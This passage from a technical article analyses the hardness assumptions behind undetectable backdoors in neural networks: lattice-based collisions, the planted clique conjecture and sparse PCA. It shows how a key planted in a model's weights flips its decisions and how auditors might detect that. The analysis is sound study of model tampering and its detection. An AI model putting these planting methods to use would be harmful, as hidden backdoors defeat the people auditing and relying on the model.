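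That assumption concerns Gaussian matrices, while the attacker has a planted one. The bound on the average of N² extends the assumption to planted matrices, because it means that an attack that succeeds with probability p on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least about p² on Gaussian ones. If p is not negligible, this contradicts the assumption. Total variation distance is too crude for this argument, since a distance of 0.1 would still allow an attack that works on 10% of planted matrices and on no Gaussian ones.

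An attacker with unlimited time could find z by trying all 2ⁿ sign vectors, so no backdoor of this kind can have strength above 1 without a hardness assumption. If the assumption were false, Snoogle's tampering would stay just as hidden, but others might produce equally good collisions.

### Number balancing and the symmetric perceptron

With a single row, the attacker's task is called number balancing, or number partitioning when every number must get a sign. In number partitioning, the solver gives each of n Gaussian numbers a plus or minus sign so that the total is as close to zero as possible. Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published the best known efficient method in 1982. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Starting from 1.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.4, it produces 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.4 and 0.2, and finally 0.2, which is the best possible. On long lists,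 its totals are much larger than the best possible. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, the best total is around 2^(−1,000,000), while the method reaches about 2^(−400).

In the symmetric perceptron problem, a single choice of signs has to balance all m rows. One efficient method takes the columns in order and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shorter. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of this method. Each new column adds about m to the squared length of the total, and choosing the better sign subtracts about 1.6 times the length from it. The two effects balance when the length is about 0.63m, however many columns there are. Random signs would give a length of √(mn), which is larger by a factor of about 1.6√(n/m). In the million-input example, the method improves on random signs by a factor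 of 16, while the best solution improves on them by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰.

The same paper allows x to have any whole-number entries from −B to B, as an attack on the network requires. In the table, κ is the size of the result relative to the size of a typical vector of the same length, and a smaller κ is harder to reach.

| Problem | Smallest κ for which solutions exist | Best efficient algorithm | Proven hard below | Lattice assumption |
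|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number balancing | 2^(−n) | 2^(−c·log² n) | 2^(−(log n)^(3+ε)) | Sub-exponential |
| Symmetric perceptron | 2^(−n/m) | √(m/n) | (m/n)^(1/2+ε) | Polynomial |
| Whole numbers up to B | (2B+1)^(−n/m) | √(m/n)/B | 1/(B·n^(1/2+ε)) | Polynomial |

The entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors. The last row leaves a gap of about √m between what algorithms achieve and what the lattice proof rules out. Bogdanov and colleagues give other evidence of hardness in that range, based on the overlap gap property. They prove that certain groups of solutions, all separated by the same intermediate angle, almost never exist. An algorithm that sets the entries of x in order, without using later columns, would produce such a group when run on several matrices with the same early columns. It must therefore fail, at least if it fixes the approximate length of x in advance. The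 evidence does not cover algorithms that use the whole matrix at once, such as lattice reduction.

### From worst-case lattices to collisions

A survey by David Gamarnik had called for a proof that perceptron problems are as hard as some worst-case problem. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, provided one. They show how to use a perceptron solver to shorten a long basis of any lattice in m dimensions:

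1. Draw n Gaussian vectors that are wide compared with the spacing of the lattice. Their positions within the parallelepiped spanned by the basis are then almost uniform.
2. Write each position as fractions of the basis vectors. This gives an m-by-n matrix of random numbers that has almost the same distribution for every lattice. A further sampling step makes it Gaussian.
3. Ask the solver for signs that make the signed sum of the columns a vector e with tiny entries.
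4. Take the same signed sum of the original Gaussian vectors, and subtract the combination of basis vectors whose coefficients are the entries of e. The result is a lattice point.

The Gaussian vectors contribute an amount to this point's length that does not depend on the basis, and e contributes a small fraction of the basis's length. So if the basis is much longer than it needs to be, the new point is shorter than the basis vectors, and repeating the process produces short vectors. For e to be small enough, n has to be a large power of m. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where n is a fixed multiple of m.

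Bogdanov and colleagues take a shorter route through CLWE. They use CLWE vectors as the columns of A and use a solver to find small integers x that make Ax nearly zero. Combining the noisy labels with the same integers cancels the secret. The result is close to an integer if the labels are genuine and uniform modulo 1 if they are random. A collision finder therefore solves CLWE.

The direct reduction makes a weaker assumption than the CLWE route, requiring only that ordinary computers cannot find short vectors, or solve one of two related problems, in the worst case. The CLWE route requires either that quantum computers cannot find short vectors or that ordinary computers cannot solve GapSVP, a yes-or-no problem that may be easier. One abstract of *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* gives LWE as the assumption, which is stronger than the proof needs.

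For the perceptron problem, it is enough to assume polynomial hardness, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the lattice problems within a polynomial factor, as in most lattice cryptography. The dimension of these lattices is m, the number of rows, so Snoogle wants m to be large for security. But Snoogle also wants m to be much smaller than n for secrecy and strength, so the input has to be very long.

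Number balancing needs a stronger assumption because it has only one row. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan use the Chinese remainder theorem to pack all the coordinates of a lattice vector into a single number. The packing works only if the list has a length of about 2^(ℓᵃ) for lattices of dimension ℓ, where a is a constant below 1. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the list then takes sub-exponential time in ℓ. Ruling out such an algorithm requires assuming that no algorithm solves the lattice problems within a factor of 2^(ℓᵃ) in about 2^(ℓᵃ) time, for any a below ½.

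Known algorithms already achieve this at a = ½, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, so even a small improvement, such as reducing the exponent from ℓ^0.5 to ℓ^0.49, would break the assumption. The backdoor theorem for deep networks uses the perceptron problem and does not depend on this assumption. Number balancing supports only a separate theorem for networks whose first layer has a single output.

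### Tests at small sizes

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa planted solutions in matrices with 100 columns and tried three methods of finding competing solutions with entries of −1, 0 or +1. The first picks the shortest column of the matrix A. The second is the sign-by-sign method described above. The third takes a random vector that A maps to exactly zero and replaces each entry with its sign. The paper reports the best of 100 runs for the second and third methods.

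| Rows (m) | Planted | Shortest column | Sign by sign | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The paper labels these figures as lengths of Az, but they make sense only as lengths divided by √n and by the length of z, because a column of ten Gaussian numbers typically has a length of about 3 and almost never one as short as 0.14. This division doesn't change the comparison between the planted and sign-by-sign solutions. With 10 rows, the planted solution is almost 200 million times better.

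The theorem does not cover a gap this large, because for 10 rows it requires κ to be at least about 0.001, and the tests used about 10⁻⁹. At 0.001, the planted solution would be only about 130 times better than the sign-by-sign one, and the corresponding factor for 30 rows would be about 3. With κ at 10⁻⁹ and 10 rows, a Gaussian matrix has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of having any solution, so a tester with unlimited time could recognize the planted matrix by finding its solution.

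Such a small κ also helps lattice algorithms. The planted solution becomes an unusually short vector in a lattice of dimension n, and LLL is guaranteed to find it if no other vector is nearly as short. The paper therefore treats LLL as the limit on how small κ can be. In tests with up to 50 columns and n = 10m/3, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). With more than 50 columns, the researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for any κ.

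That expectation seems too optimistic, because lattice software can work with more digits. An attacker also does not need LLL at n = 100, since a desktop computer can find the shortest vector in a lattice of that dimension. The gaps in the table show that three simple methods fail, but they are not evidence of security against lattice attacks at this size.

The researchers also planted a key in a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so a network that meets the conditions can still learn something useful. Adding a multiple of the key to a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than switching to a picture of another ankle boot did.

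At these dimensions, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the asymptotic bound is not very informative about how well the tampering is hidden. The paper does not determine the exact distance, but an auditor could already get an advantage of about 0.16 by adding up squares. The formula for strength is no more informative, since 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √(mn) is 448. Snoogle could make the collisions far closer by choosing a smaller κ, but would then lose the statistical guarantee. According to the paper, it is plausible that efficient testers would still miss the tampering. The backdoor's secrecy would then depend again on a hardness assumption, and the paper gives no reduction to support it.

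## The planted clique conjecture

The Fourier-feature backdoor and the statistically undetectable one both rely on lattice problems. For their second white-box backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues assume instead that no efficient algorithm can detect a clique hidden in a random graph.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The planted clique problem starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. The graph is then either left alone or changed by picking k vertices at random and adding every missing edge among them. The solver sees only the resulting graph and must decide which happened. The planted clique conjecture is that, for any constant α between 0 and 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this reliably when k = n^(1/2−α). Mark Jerrum in 1992 and Luděk Kučera in 1995 introduced the search version, in which the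 solver must find the clique. Michael Saks later suggested the detection version.

### Three ranges of clique size

Random graphs contain cliques by chance. A random graph with a million vertices has an expected 130 or so cliques of 33 vertices and about 0.0004 of 34 vertices, so its largest clique almost always has 33 vertices. For large n, the largest clique that occurs by chance has close to 2 log₂ n vertices, although this formula gives 40 for a million vertices because it ignores lower-order terms. A planted clique smaller than the largest chance clique cannot be distinguished from the others, even with unlimited computation.

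Large planted cliques are easy to find. In a million-vertex graph, the number of edges per vertex has a standard deviation of 500. A planted clique of 10,000 vertices gives each member about 5,000 extra edges, so the members are the vertices with the most edges. Spectral methods can detect a clique once k exceeds √n. They compute the leading eigenvalue or eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix, which combines weak signals from all the members.

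Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lowered the constant in front of √n. They take a small pattern, such as a tree, and consider every way of placing it on the vertices. For each placement, they multiply +1 for every edge of the pattern that is present in the graph and −1 for every edge that is missing, then sum these products over all placements. The products average zero in a random graph, but every placement inside the clique contributes +1. Counting trees works for cliques down to 0.61√n, which matches an earlier message-passing algorithm, and slightly more connected patterns work down to 0.332√n.

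| Method | Smallest clique | With a million vertices | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertices with most edges | C√(n log n) | Several thousand | n² |
| Largest eigenvalue (detection only) | √n | 1,000 | Polynomial |
| Message passing | 0.61√n | 607 | n² log n |
| Pattern counting | 0.332√n | 332 | n^2.25 |
| Pattern counting with guessing | 0.107√n | 107 | n^3.72 |

The exponent 2.25 is the exponent of matrix multiplication. If it were 2, as long conjectured, pattern counting would be about as fast as message passing.

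These algorithms do not contradict the conjecture, because n^(1/2−α) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of √n as n grows. But they limit what the conjecture implies for a graph of a given size. With a million vertices, n^0.4 is about 251, and an algorithm with an exponent below 3 can already find a clique of that size.

### A quasi-polynomial search

When the planted clique has between 2 log₂ n and √n vertices, a solver can always fall back on checking every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices. This takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the exponential time of the best attacks on unstructured lattices.

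A better search guesses a few members of the clique and keeps only the vertices joined to all of them. Each correct guess removes half of the other vertices and none of the clique. Suppose k is 100 and n is a million. After six correct guesses, about 15,600 vertices remain, including the other 94 members. Since 94 is 0.75 times the square root of 15,600, message passing can find those members. If the solver picks each guess from the vertices still remaining, all six are correct about once in 2⁶⁵ attempts. Each attempt takes at least 2²⁸ operations, so the whole search takes about 2⁹³ operations.

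The search takes more steps than anyone can carry out, but storing the graph requires 62 gigabytes. A public key for FrodoKEM, an encryption system based on unstructured lattices, takes about 10 kilobytes and is harder to break. A designer could make the search harder by using a smaller clique, but the search never needs to guess more than a constant multiple of log n vertices.

In *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences*, Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm (2020) conjecture that no algorithm improves on the best known running time by more than a constant factor in the exponent. They modelled this conjecture on the exponential time hypothesis. The refutation of that hypothesis has no direct consequence for planted clique, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims that the best known exponent is optimal.

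The edge probability of 1/2 also matters. Göbel, Ruff and Schiller (2025), in *Robust Algorithms for Finding Cliques in Random Intersection Graphs via Sum-of-Squares*, note that simple algorithms can find planted cliques much smaller than √n when the probability shrinks like a power of 1/n. In 2000, Ari Juels and Marcus Peinado proposed using a probability close to 1 instead. Researchers conjecture that this version is exponentially hard, but they have studied it much less.

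### What counting edges reveals

Planting a clique adds about k²/4 edges. In a random graph the total number of edges has a standard deviation of about n/(2√2), so the shift is k²/(√2·n) standard deviations. A solver who answers "planted" whenever the total is above a threshold halfway between the two averages gains an advantage equal to this shift times 1/√(2π), the height of the bell curve at its centre:

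advantage ≈ k²/(2√π·n) ≈ 0.28·k²/n.

Planting a clique of 100 vertices in a random graph of a million adds about 2,500 edges to a total with a standard deviation of about 354,000, so counting edges gives an advantage of 0.003. This is too small to be useful on one graph. But a solver with 180,000 independent graphs, either all planted or all random, could add up their edge counts, and planting would shift the sum by three standard deviations.

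Cryptographic definitions require an efficient distinguisher's advantage to be negligible. Planted clique cannot meet this requirement for any k, since even at k = 2 log₂ n the advantage can be more than 1/n for large n. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) points out that a published result on NP-complete problems had assumed an advantage below 1/n, and shows how to repair the result.

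A cryptographer can amplify the hardness by encoding one secret bit as the parity of many bits, each hidden by its own graph. An attacker needs information about every bit to predict the parity, so the advantage over random guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of graphs. This works for encryption, where the designer chooses the format, but is less useful for a backdoor because a backdoored model has to look like an honestly trained one.

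In *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) instead change how the clique is planted, adjusting the distribution of planted graphs so that simple statistics, including the number of edges, almost match those of random graphs. If the planted clique conjecture holds, then for any constant D chosen in advance, every efficient solver has an advantage below n^(−D). This bound is still not negligible in the strict sense, because each D requires a different distribution.

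### Equivalent forms of the conjecture

Researchers have stated the conjecture in many ways, with different success probabilities and rules for choosing k. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that eleven of these statements are equivalent. In particular, if either finding the clique or detecting it has a reliable polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for some α, then so does the other.

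One step of the proof turns a weak detector into a reliable one. The solver draws many random subgraphs from a large graph, each containing a proportionally smaller part of any planted clique. It runs the detector on all of them and compares the share labeled "planted" with the share for truly random graphs. This works only if the detector's advantage is well above k²/n. Edge counting cannot be amplified this way, because averaging over the subgraphs only recovers the number of edges in the large graph, where random variation still hides the clique.

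If the conjecture is true, edge counting is therefore nearly the best detector. Any efficient detector that beats it by a factor of n^γ, for a constant γ above 0, would lead to an algorithm that finds cliques. Nagda and Raghavendra sharpened this to show that no efficient detector can improve on the formula above by even a constant factor. Both results are for the version where each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n. For a clique of fixed size, Hirahara and Shimizu leave open what the smallest achievable advantage is when k is between n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

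In the search version, by contrast, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding the clique if the conjecture holds. The conjecture therefore implies that a one-way function exists, namely the function that takes a graph and a set of k vertices and returns the graph with every pair of those vertices joined. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which in turn are enough to build the backdoor that is undetectable through queries.

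### The lack of a standard worst-case reduction

Nobody has derived the hardness of planted clique from a standard worst-case problem, as Regev did for learning with errors. The closest result is another of the eleven equivalent statements, which concerns the worst case among incompressible graphs. A graph is incompressible if no program much shorter than the graph can print it. Finding even approximately largest cliques in arbitrary graphs is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it stays hard when the graph has to be incompressible.

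*ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) proves that a worst-case relative of planted clique is hard if the exponential time hypothesis is true, and describes this as circumstantial evidence for the planted clique conjecture. The argument would probably still work if the hypothesis were refuted, because a superpolynomial lower bound should need a much weaker assumption. However, the result is not direct evidence about random graphs, because it concerns the worst case.

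### Lower bounds for restricted algorithms

Most of the evidence consists of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail for clique sizes below √n. The oldest proof concerns the Metropolis process, which moves between cliques by adding or removing one vertex at a time, with a bias toward larger ones. Jerrum proved in 1992 that, from some starting points, the process takes more than polynomial time to find a planted clique of size n^(1/2−α). This is weak evidence because the process also fails, as Kunisky and Mao note, on cliques of order √n, which spectral methods find easily.

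Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms average over independent samples, which a single graph does not provide, so the proof uses a bipartite version of the problem in which each vertex on one side counts as a sample. Like other statistical-query bounds, this bound does not cover algebraic methods.

The sum-of-squares method is a series of increasingly powerful convex programs. The degree-d program takes n^(O(d)) time to solve, and low-degree programs already capture many spectral algorithms. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) that the degree-d program fails for cliques smaller than about n^(1/2−c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant. For fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 very slowly as n grows. If c were 1, for example, the degree-4 bound for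 a graph with a million vertices would cover only cliques smaller than about two vertices.

Their main result concerns refutation, the task of certifying that a random graph has no clique of size k. An algorithm that refutes can also detect a planted clique, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Refutation is not among the eleven equivalent statements. The proof also rules out the most natural way of using sum-of-squares for detection and some ways of using it to find the clique.

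The fourth class of algorithms is low-degree polynomials. Each possible edge is a variable that equals 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not, so the total number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial is useful for detection if planting a clique changes its average by much more than its standard deviation on random graphs. For cliques of size n^(1/2−α), no polynomial of degree well below (log n)² meets this condition. The number of cliques slightly larger than those that occur naturally does meet it, but this polynomial has degree of order (log n)² and takes quasi-polynomial time to evaluate.

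### Counterexamples to the low-degree heuristic

The calculation for low-degree polynomials is usually fairly easy. According to *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026), its predictions match the limits of the best known algorithms for planted clique, sparse PCA and many other problems. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, in general, if polynomials of degree somewhat above log n fail, then no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, provided that the hidden structure does not depend on how the vertices are labelled and that a constant fraction of the edges are replaced by fresh coin flips. This noise is meant to rule out fragile methods such as Gaussian elimination.

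Hopkins's low-degree conjecture is false. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) refuted the original wording by exploiting its definition of noise, and suggested a simple repair. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) then found graphs that meet all the conditions and on which polynomials of degree almost n fail, although a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, March 2026) added a natural statistical problem that the low-degree heuristic wrongly predicts to be hard, though the problem falls outside the exact terms of Hopkins's conjecture.

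In July, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version for graphs. Mao gives each vertex a secret point and computes each edge from the points at its two ends. Any small set of edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in distinguishing the graph from a random one. To distinguish them, Mao's test picks a few dozen vertices as anchors. The edges from any other vertex to the anchors are all simple polynomials of that vertex's secret point, and so are the products of a few such edges. These products satisfy more linear relations than random bits would, and Gaussian elimination detects the extra relations even after a small constant amount of noise is added. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

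Mao's random graphs are the same as those in planted clique, but the test does not detect cliques. It checks only the edges between the anchors and about √n other vertices. With 50 anchors and a million vertices, the chance that any pair it checks lies inside a planted clique of 100 vertices is about 1 in 2,000. More generally, the counterexample depends on an algebraic rule that links edges across the whole graph, whereas the edges outside a planted clique are independent.

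Even if true, Hopkins's conjecture would not have implied the planted clique conjecture, because it covers only problems with added noise. The noise removes some of the clique's edges, and a problem that is hard with noise can be easy without it. The low-degree lower bound for planted clique still holds for low-degree polynomials, but it is now weaker evidence about other algorithms. Hsieh and colleagues tried to prove which algorithms such bounds rule out. For noisy symmetric matrices with Gaussian entries, they ruled out tests that count any one pattern of constant size. Ruling out spectral methods would require extending the result to patterns with about log n vertices.

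The loss is greater for newer assumptions that have withstood fewer attacks. One example is the planted random subgraph problem, which cryptographers have used for secret sharing. *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (Bogdanov, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gave low-degree evidence for its hardness. Mao developed the final counterexample in discussion with GPT-5.6 and used GPT-6 to speed up the test, so more surprises of this kind seem likely.

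### Quantum algorithms

None of these lower bounds automatically applies to quantum computers. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026) looked for an efficient quantum detector in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* and did not find one. Their first approach stores the graph in about log n qubits, but a detector would then need more than n copies of this state, whatever measurement it used. Their second approach uses weak Schur sampling, a standard measurement based on symmetry, but the result depends only on the number of edges, so it is no more useful than counting them.

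The study did find that a single quantum superposition of all the graphs in the planted distribution would be enough to detect the planting in time n². That does not threaten a backdoor, because an inspector receives one ordinary graph and has no way to turn it into such a superposition. The study rules out only a few measurements and does not try many others, so the hardness of planted clique for quantum computers remains a separate assumption.

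### Public-key encryption from planted clique

The one-way function above is enough for signatures and for encryption with a shared secret key. Public-key encryption seems to need more structure, and for decades nobody could make essential use of the standard planted clique problem to build it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) did so with a second assumption.

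Their planted clique assumption is stronger than the usual one in that it also rules out algorithms that take time n^((log n)^α) for some constant α between 0 and 1. This is more than polynomial but less than the time the quasi-polynomial search takes. The assumption is otherwise modest, because it has to hold for only one α and one clique size n^δ, and it allows attackers an advantage of up to 1/3, so the advantage from counting edges doesn't contradict it.

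The second assumption concerns noisy linear equations modulo a large prime. Each equation involves only k of the n variables (k is not the size of a clique), and the equations must form an expander, meaning that any small group of them involves many different variables. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell the noisy right-hand sides from random numbers. Roughly, the key holder uses a graph to choose the variables in each equation, and a planted clique in that graph provides the trapdoor for decryption. If attackers cannot distinguish this graph from a random one, they also cannot distinguish the equations from ones without a trapdoor, whose right-hand sides look random under the second assumption.

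The second assumption is less secure than the first. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) had already found noisy equations modulo 2 that form an expander but are easy to solve, so expansion alone does not guarantee hardness. Ghosal and colleagues use a large modulus and random coefficients, and they know of no counterexample for that case.

The scheme is impractical because an attacker can find the clique in quasi-polynomial time and the graphs would have to be enormous. It gives cryptanalysts a reason to attack the planted clique problem, which until now has mostly interested complexity theorists and statisticians, but it does not make the conjecture any more likely to be true.

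## Sparse PCA and backdoors in ReLU networks

The second white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is for networks of random ReLU features, where a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A statistical problem called sparse PCA links this backdoor to planted clique. Principal component analysis (PCA) means finding the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA adds the requirement that a direction have only a few non-zero coordinates.

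### The hidden spike

A solver receives m vectors in d dimensions. In one case, all the coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. In the other, the vectors are Gaussian with covariance matrix

I + θ·vvᵀ,

where v is a secret unit vector with k non-zero coordinates, typically each +1/√k or −1/√k. The variance is then 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, and the solver has to decide which case it is facing.

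A simple test compares the variances of the coordinates. In the spiked case, k of them have variance 1 + θ/k. The solver estimates each variance by averaging m squares, with an error whose standard deviation is √(2/m). The largest of d such errors is about √(2 ln d) times this standard deviation, or 2√(ln d/m). The test can therefore distinguish the spiked coordinates from the others once θ exceeds about 2k√(ln d/m).

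The table compares this test with two others, for a million vectors in a million dimensions and a spike on 32 coordinates. The first two rows omit constant factors, and the second also omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Smallest θ | Value for m = d = 1,000,000 and k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every set of k coordinates | √(k·ln d/m) | 0.02 |
| Limit of the hardness proofs | k/√m | 0.03 |
| Comparing coordinate variances | 2k√(ln d/m) | 0.24 |
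| Largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance | √(d/m) | 1 |

Trying every set of coordinates takes exponential time. The known efficient tests need a spike about √k times stronger, and the hardness proofs show that this gap is unavoidable if the planted clique conjecture holds.

### From a clique to a spike

*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) showed that improving one particular efficient test would also give an algorithm for finding small planted cliques. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, extended this to every efficient test. Their reduction starts from a graph with N vertices that may contain a planted clique of K vertices:

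1. Pick m vertices at random to serve as samples. From the others, pick half as many vertices as the graph has to serve as coordinates.
2. For each sample, write +1 at every coordinate vertex it is joined to and −1 at the others. Add coordinates filled with coin flips until there are d, and shuffle them.
3. Multiply each sample by a random sign of its own.

Without a clique, every entry is an independent coin flip. With a clique, each sample vertex belongs to it with probability K/N, and each sample in the clique has the same sign at all of the clique's coordinates. Let v be 1/√k on k of those coordinates and zero elsewhere. The squared inner product with v is k for samples in the clique and averages 1 for the rest, so the variance along v is 1 + (k − 1)K/N. Since the conjecture allows K to be almost √N, and m can be a constant fraction of N, the spike strength θ = (k − 1)K/N can be almost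 k/√m.

The theorem rules out any efficient test when θ is below a constant times √(k^α/m), for any α below 2. It applies when m is less than d, and k is at least some fixed power of m and at most d^0.49. The bound is nearly the best possible, because Berthet and Rigollet also give an efficient test that works when θ is a constant times k√(log d/m).

The reduction produces ±1 entries, but the weights of an honest network are Gaussian. The theorem applies to tests that must work for a broad class of distributions, so it doesn't settle whether the Gaussian case alone is easier. The coordinate test illustrates the difference, since it gives no information about ±1 entries, whose squares are all 1.

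Later reductions produced Gaussian vectors, but only with θ up to about k²/m. When k is below the cube root of m, even exhaustive search cannot detect a spike that weak, so these reductions gave no evidence of computational hardness in that range. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, closed this gap in two steps. They first turn a graph into Gaussian samples with k close to √m and θ close to 1, up to logarithmic factors. They then keep a random subset of the coordinates and can add fresh Gaussian coordinates. Keeping a tenth of the coordinates divides both k and θ by about ten, so θ stays near k/√m.

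This proves hardness for θ up to about k/√m whenever k is well below both √m and √d. The number of spiked coordinates that survive is random, so the theorem applies to a version of the problem in which k and θ may vary slightly. For k above √m, *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel, 2018) had already proved hardness for θ slightly below 1, if d is at most of order m.

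Brennan and Bresler also prove that very sparse spikes remain hard to detect under a much weaker assumption. If planted cliques are hard to detect only up to size N^α, for some α below 1/2, then sparse PCA is still hard for spike strengths up to about k/√m, as long as k is below m^(α/3) and d^α. Earlier reductions turned each row of the graph's adjacency matrix into a sample, which lost information because a clique leaves a pattern in both the rows and the columns, while a spike leaves one only in the columns. The new reduction turns the adjacency matrix into an estimated covariance matrix, where a spike also forms a square block, and then generates samples to match. An algorithm that found cliques of size N^0.4 would refute the planted clique conjecture, but sparse PCA could still be hard for small k.

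The theorems establish little about a network of a specific size. With a million samples, the formulas for the first step of the main reduction give θ below 0.001, even at k = 1,000. Exhaustive search would need θ of about 0.1 at those values to find the spike, so no test could find it.

### The network and its key

In the honest network, the trainer draws m Gaussian vectors g₁, …, gₘ in d dimensions and never changes them. For an input x of length 1, the network computes the average of

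max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩)

over all m features and answers +1 if it exceeds a threshold τ. Training consists only of choosing τ.

Snoogle draws the vectors from the spiked distribution instead. The backdoor key is the secret direction v, and Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding λv to the input, which changes only k coordinates. This makes the numbers ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ vary more, and because the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, its average output rises. For a mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation s, that average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals.

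The proof of undetectability is the same as for the Fourier-feature backdoor, with spiked vectors in place of striped ones. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the key works, and they say they did not try to optimize the construction. They include the construction to show that the general approach does not depend on lattices.

### Checking the stated range

The appendix cites Brennan and Bresler for the claim that the spiked and honest vectors are indistinguishable when m is of order d, k is at most √d, and θ is at most a constant. This range is too wide. With m = d = 1,000,000, k = 32 and θ = 1, each of the 32 spiked coordinates has an excess variance of 1/32, or about 0.031. An auditor can estimate each input coordinate's variance by averaging its squared weights, and the largest error among a million honest coordinates is about 0.007. The auditor can therefore detect the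 backdoor and learn which 32 coordinates the key uses.

The problem gets worse as the network grows. If m = d and k = d^α, the test works once θ exceeds 2d^(α−1/2)·√(ln d), which tends to zero for every α below 1/2. For a constant θ, this leaves only values of k close to √d, and a second test covers those. The auditor can add up all the squared weights, as with the statistically undetectable backdoor. The spike adds θm to a total with a standard deviation of √(2md), which is a shift of

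θ·√(m/(2d))

standard deviations. With m = d and θ = 1 the shift is 0.71, which gives an advantage of about 0.28 whatever k is.

Neither test contradicts the two reductions, which prove hardness only for θ below about k/√m, or 0.03 in the example. At that value the sum of squares shifts by k/√(2d), or 0.02 standard deviations, and the advantage falls to 0.009. The shift is small only when k is well below √d, which is why the reductions need that condition. As with planted clique, the advantage is still not negligible, and pooling the sums of squares from about 18,000 separately backdoored models would give a shift of three standard deviations.

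Lowering θ makes the key, the change added to the input, longer. The appendix requires λ to be greater than 1/θ, so the key grows from about the length of the input at θ = 1 to more than 30 times that length at θ = 0.03. In general, the key has to be about √m/k times as long as the input, a ratio that grows as a power of d if m = d and k = d^α. Snoogle could avoid the longer key by building a narrower network. With about k² features, or 1,000 in the example, the reductions allow θ to be close to 1, apart from logarithmic factors.

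### Rescaling works better than the key

The condition on λ comes from a loose bound in the proof sketch. For an input x perpendicular to v, the standard deviation of ⟨gᵢ, x + λv⟩ is exactly

√(1 + λ²(1 + θ)).

This is greater than 1 whenever λ > 0, even when θ = 0, because adding any perpendicular vector makes the input longer, and the average of the features is nearly proportional to the input's length. The spike only lets the key holder make the change smaller by a factor of √(1 + θ), which is about 1.4 at θ = 1 and 1.015 at θ = 0.03.

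Someone without the key can do better by multiplying the input by 1 + λ, which also moves it a distance of λ and makes the standard deviation 1 + λ. Squaring the two standard deviations shows that the key holder gets a larger one from the same distance only if λ is greater than 2/θ. The change must then be more than twice the input's length at θ = 1, and more than 60 times its length at θ = 0.03.

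Much smaller changes are enough to flip a decision. With a million features, the average is about 0.399 for every ordinary input of length 1 and varies by only about 0.0006 between inputs, so the network gives both answers only if τ lies in that narrow band. Scaling an application up by 1%, a change of 0.01, raises its average by 0.004 and almost certainly gets it approved. Getting the same increase with the key at θ = 1 takes a change of 0.1, ten times as large.

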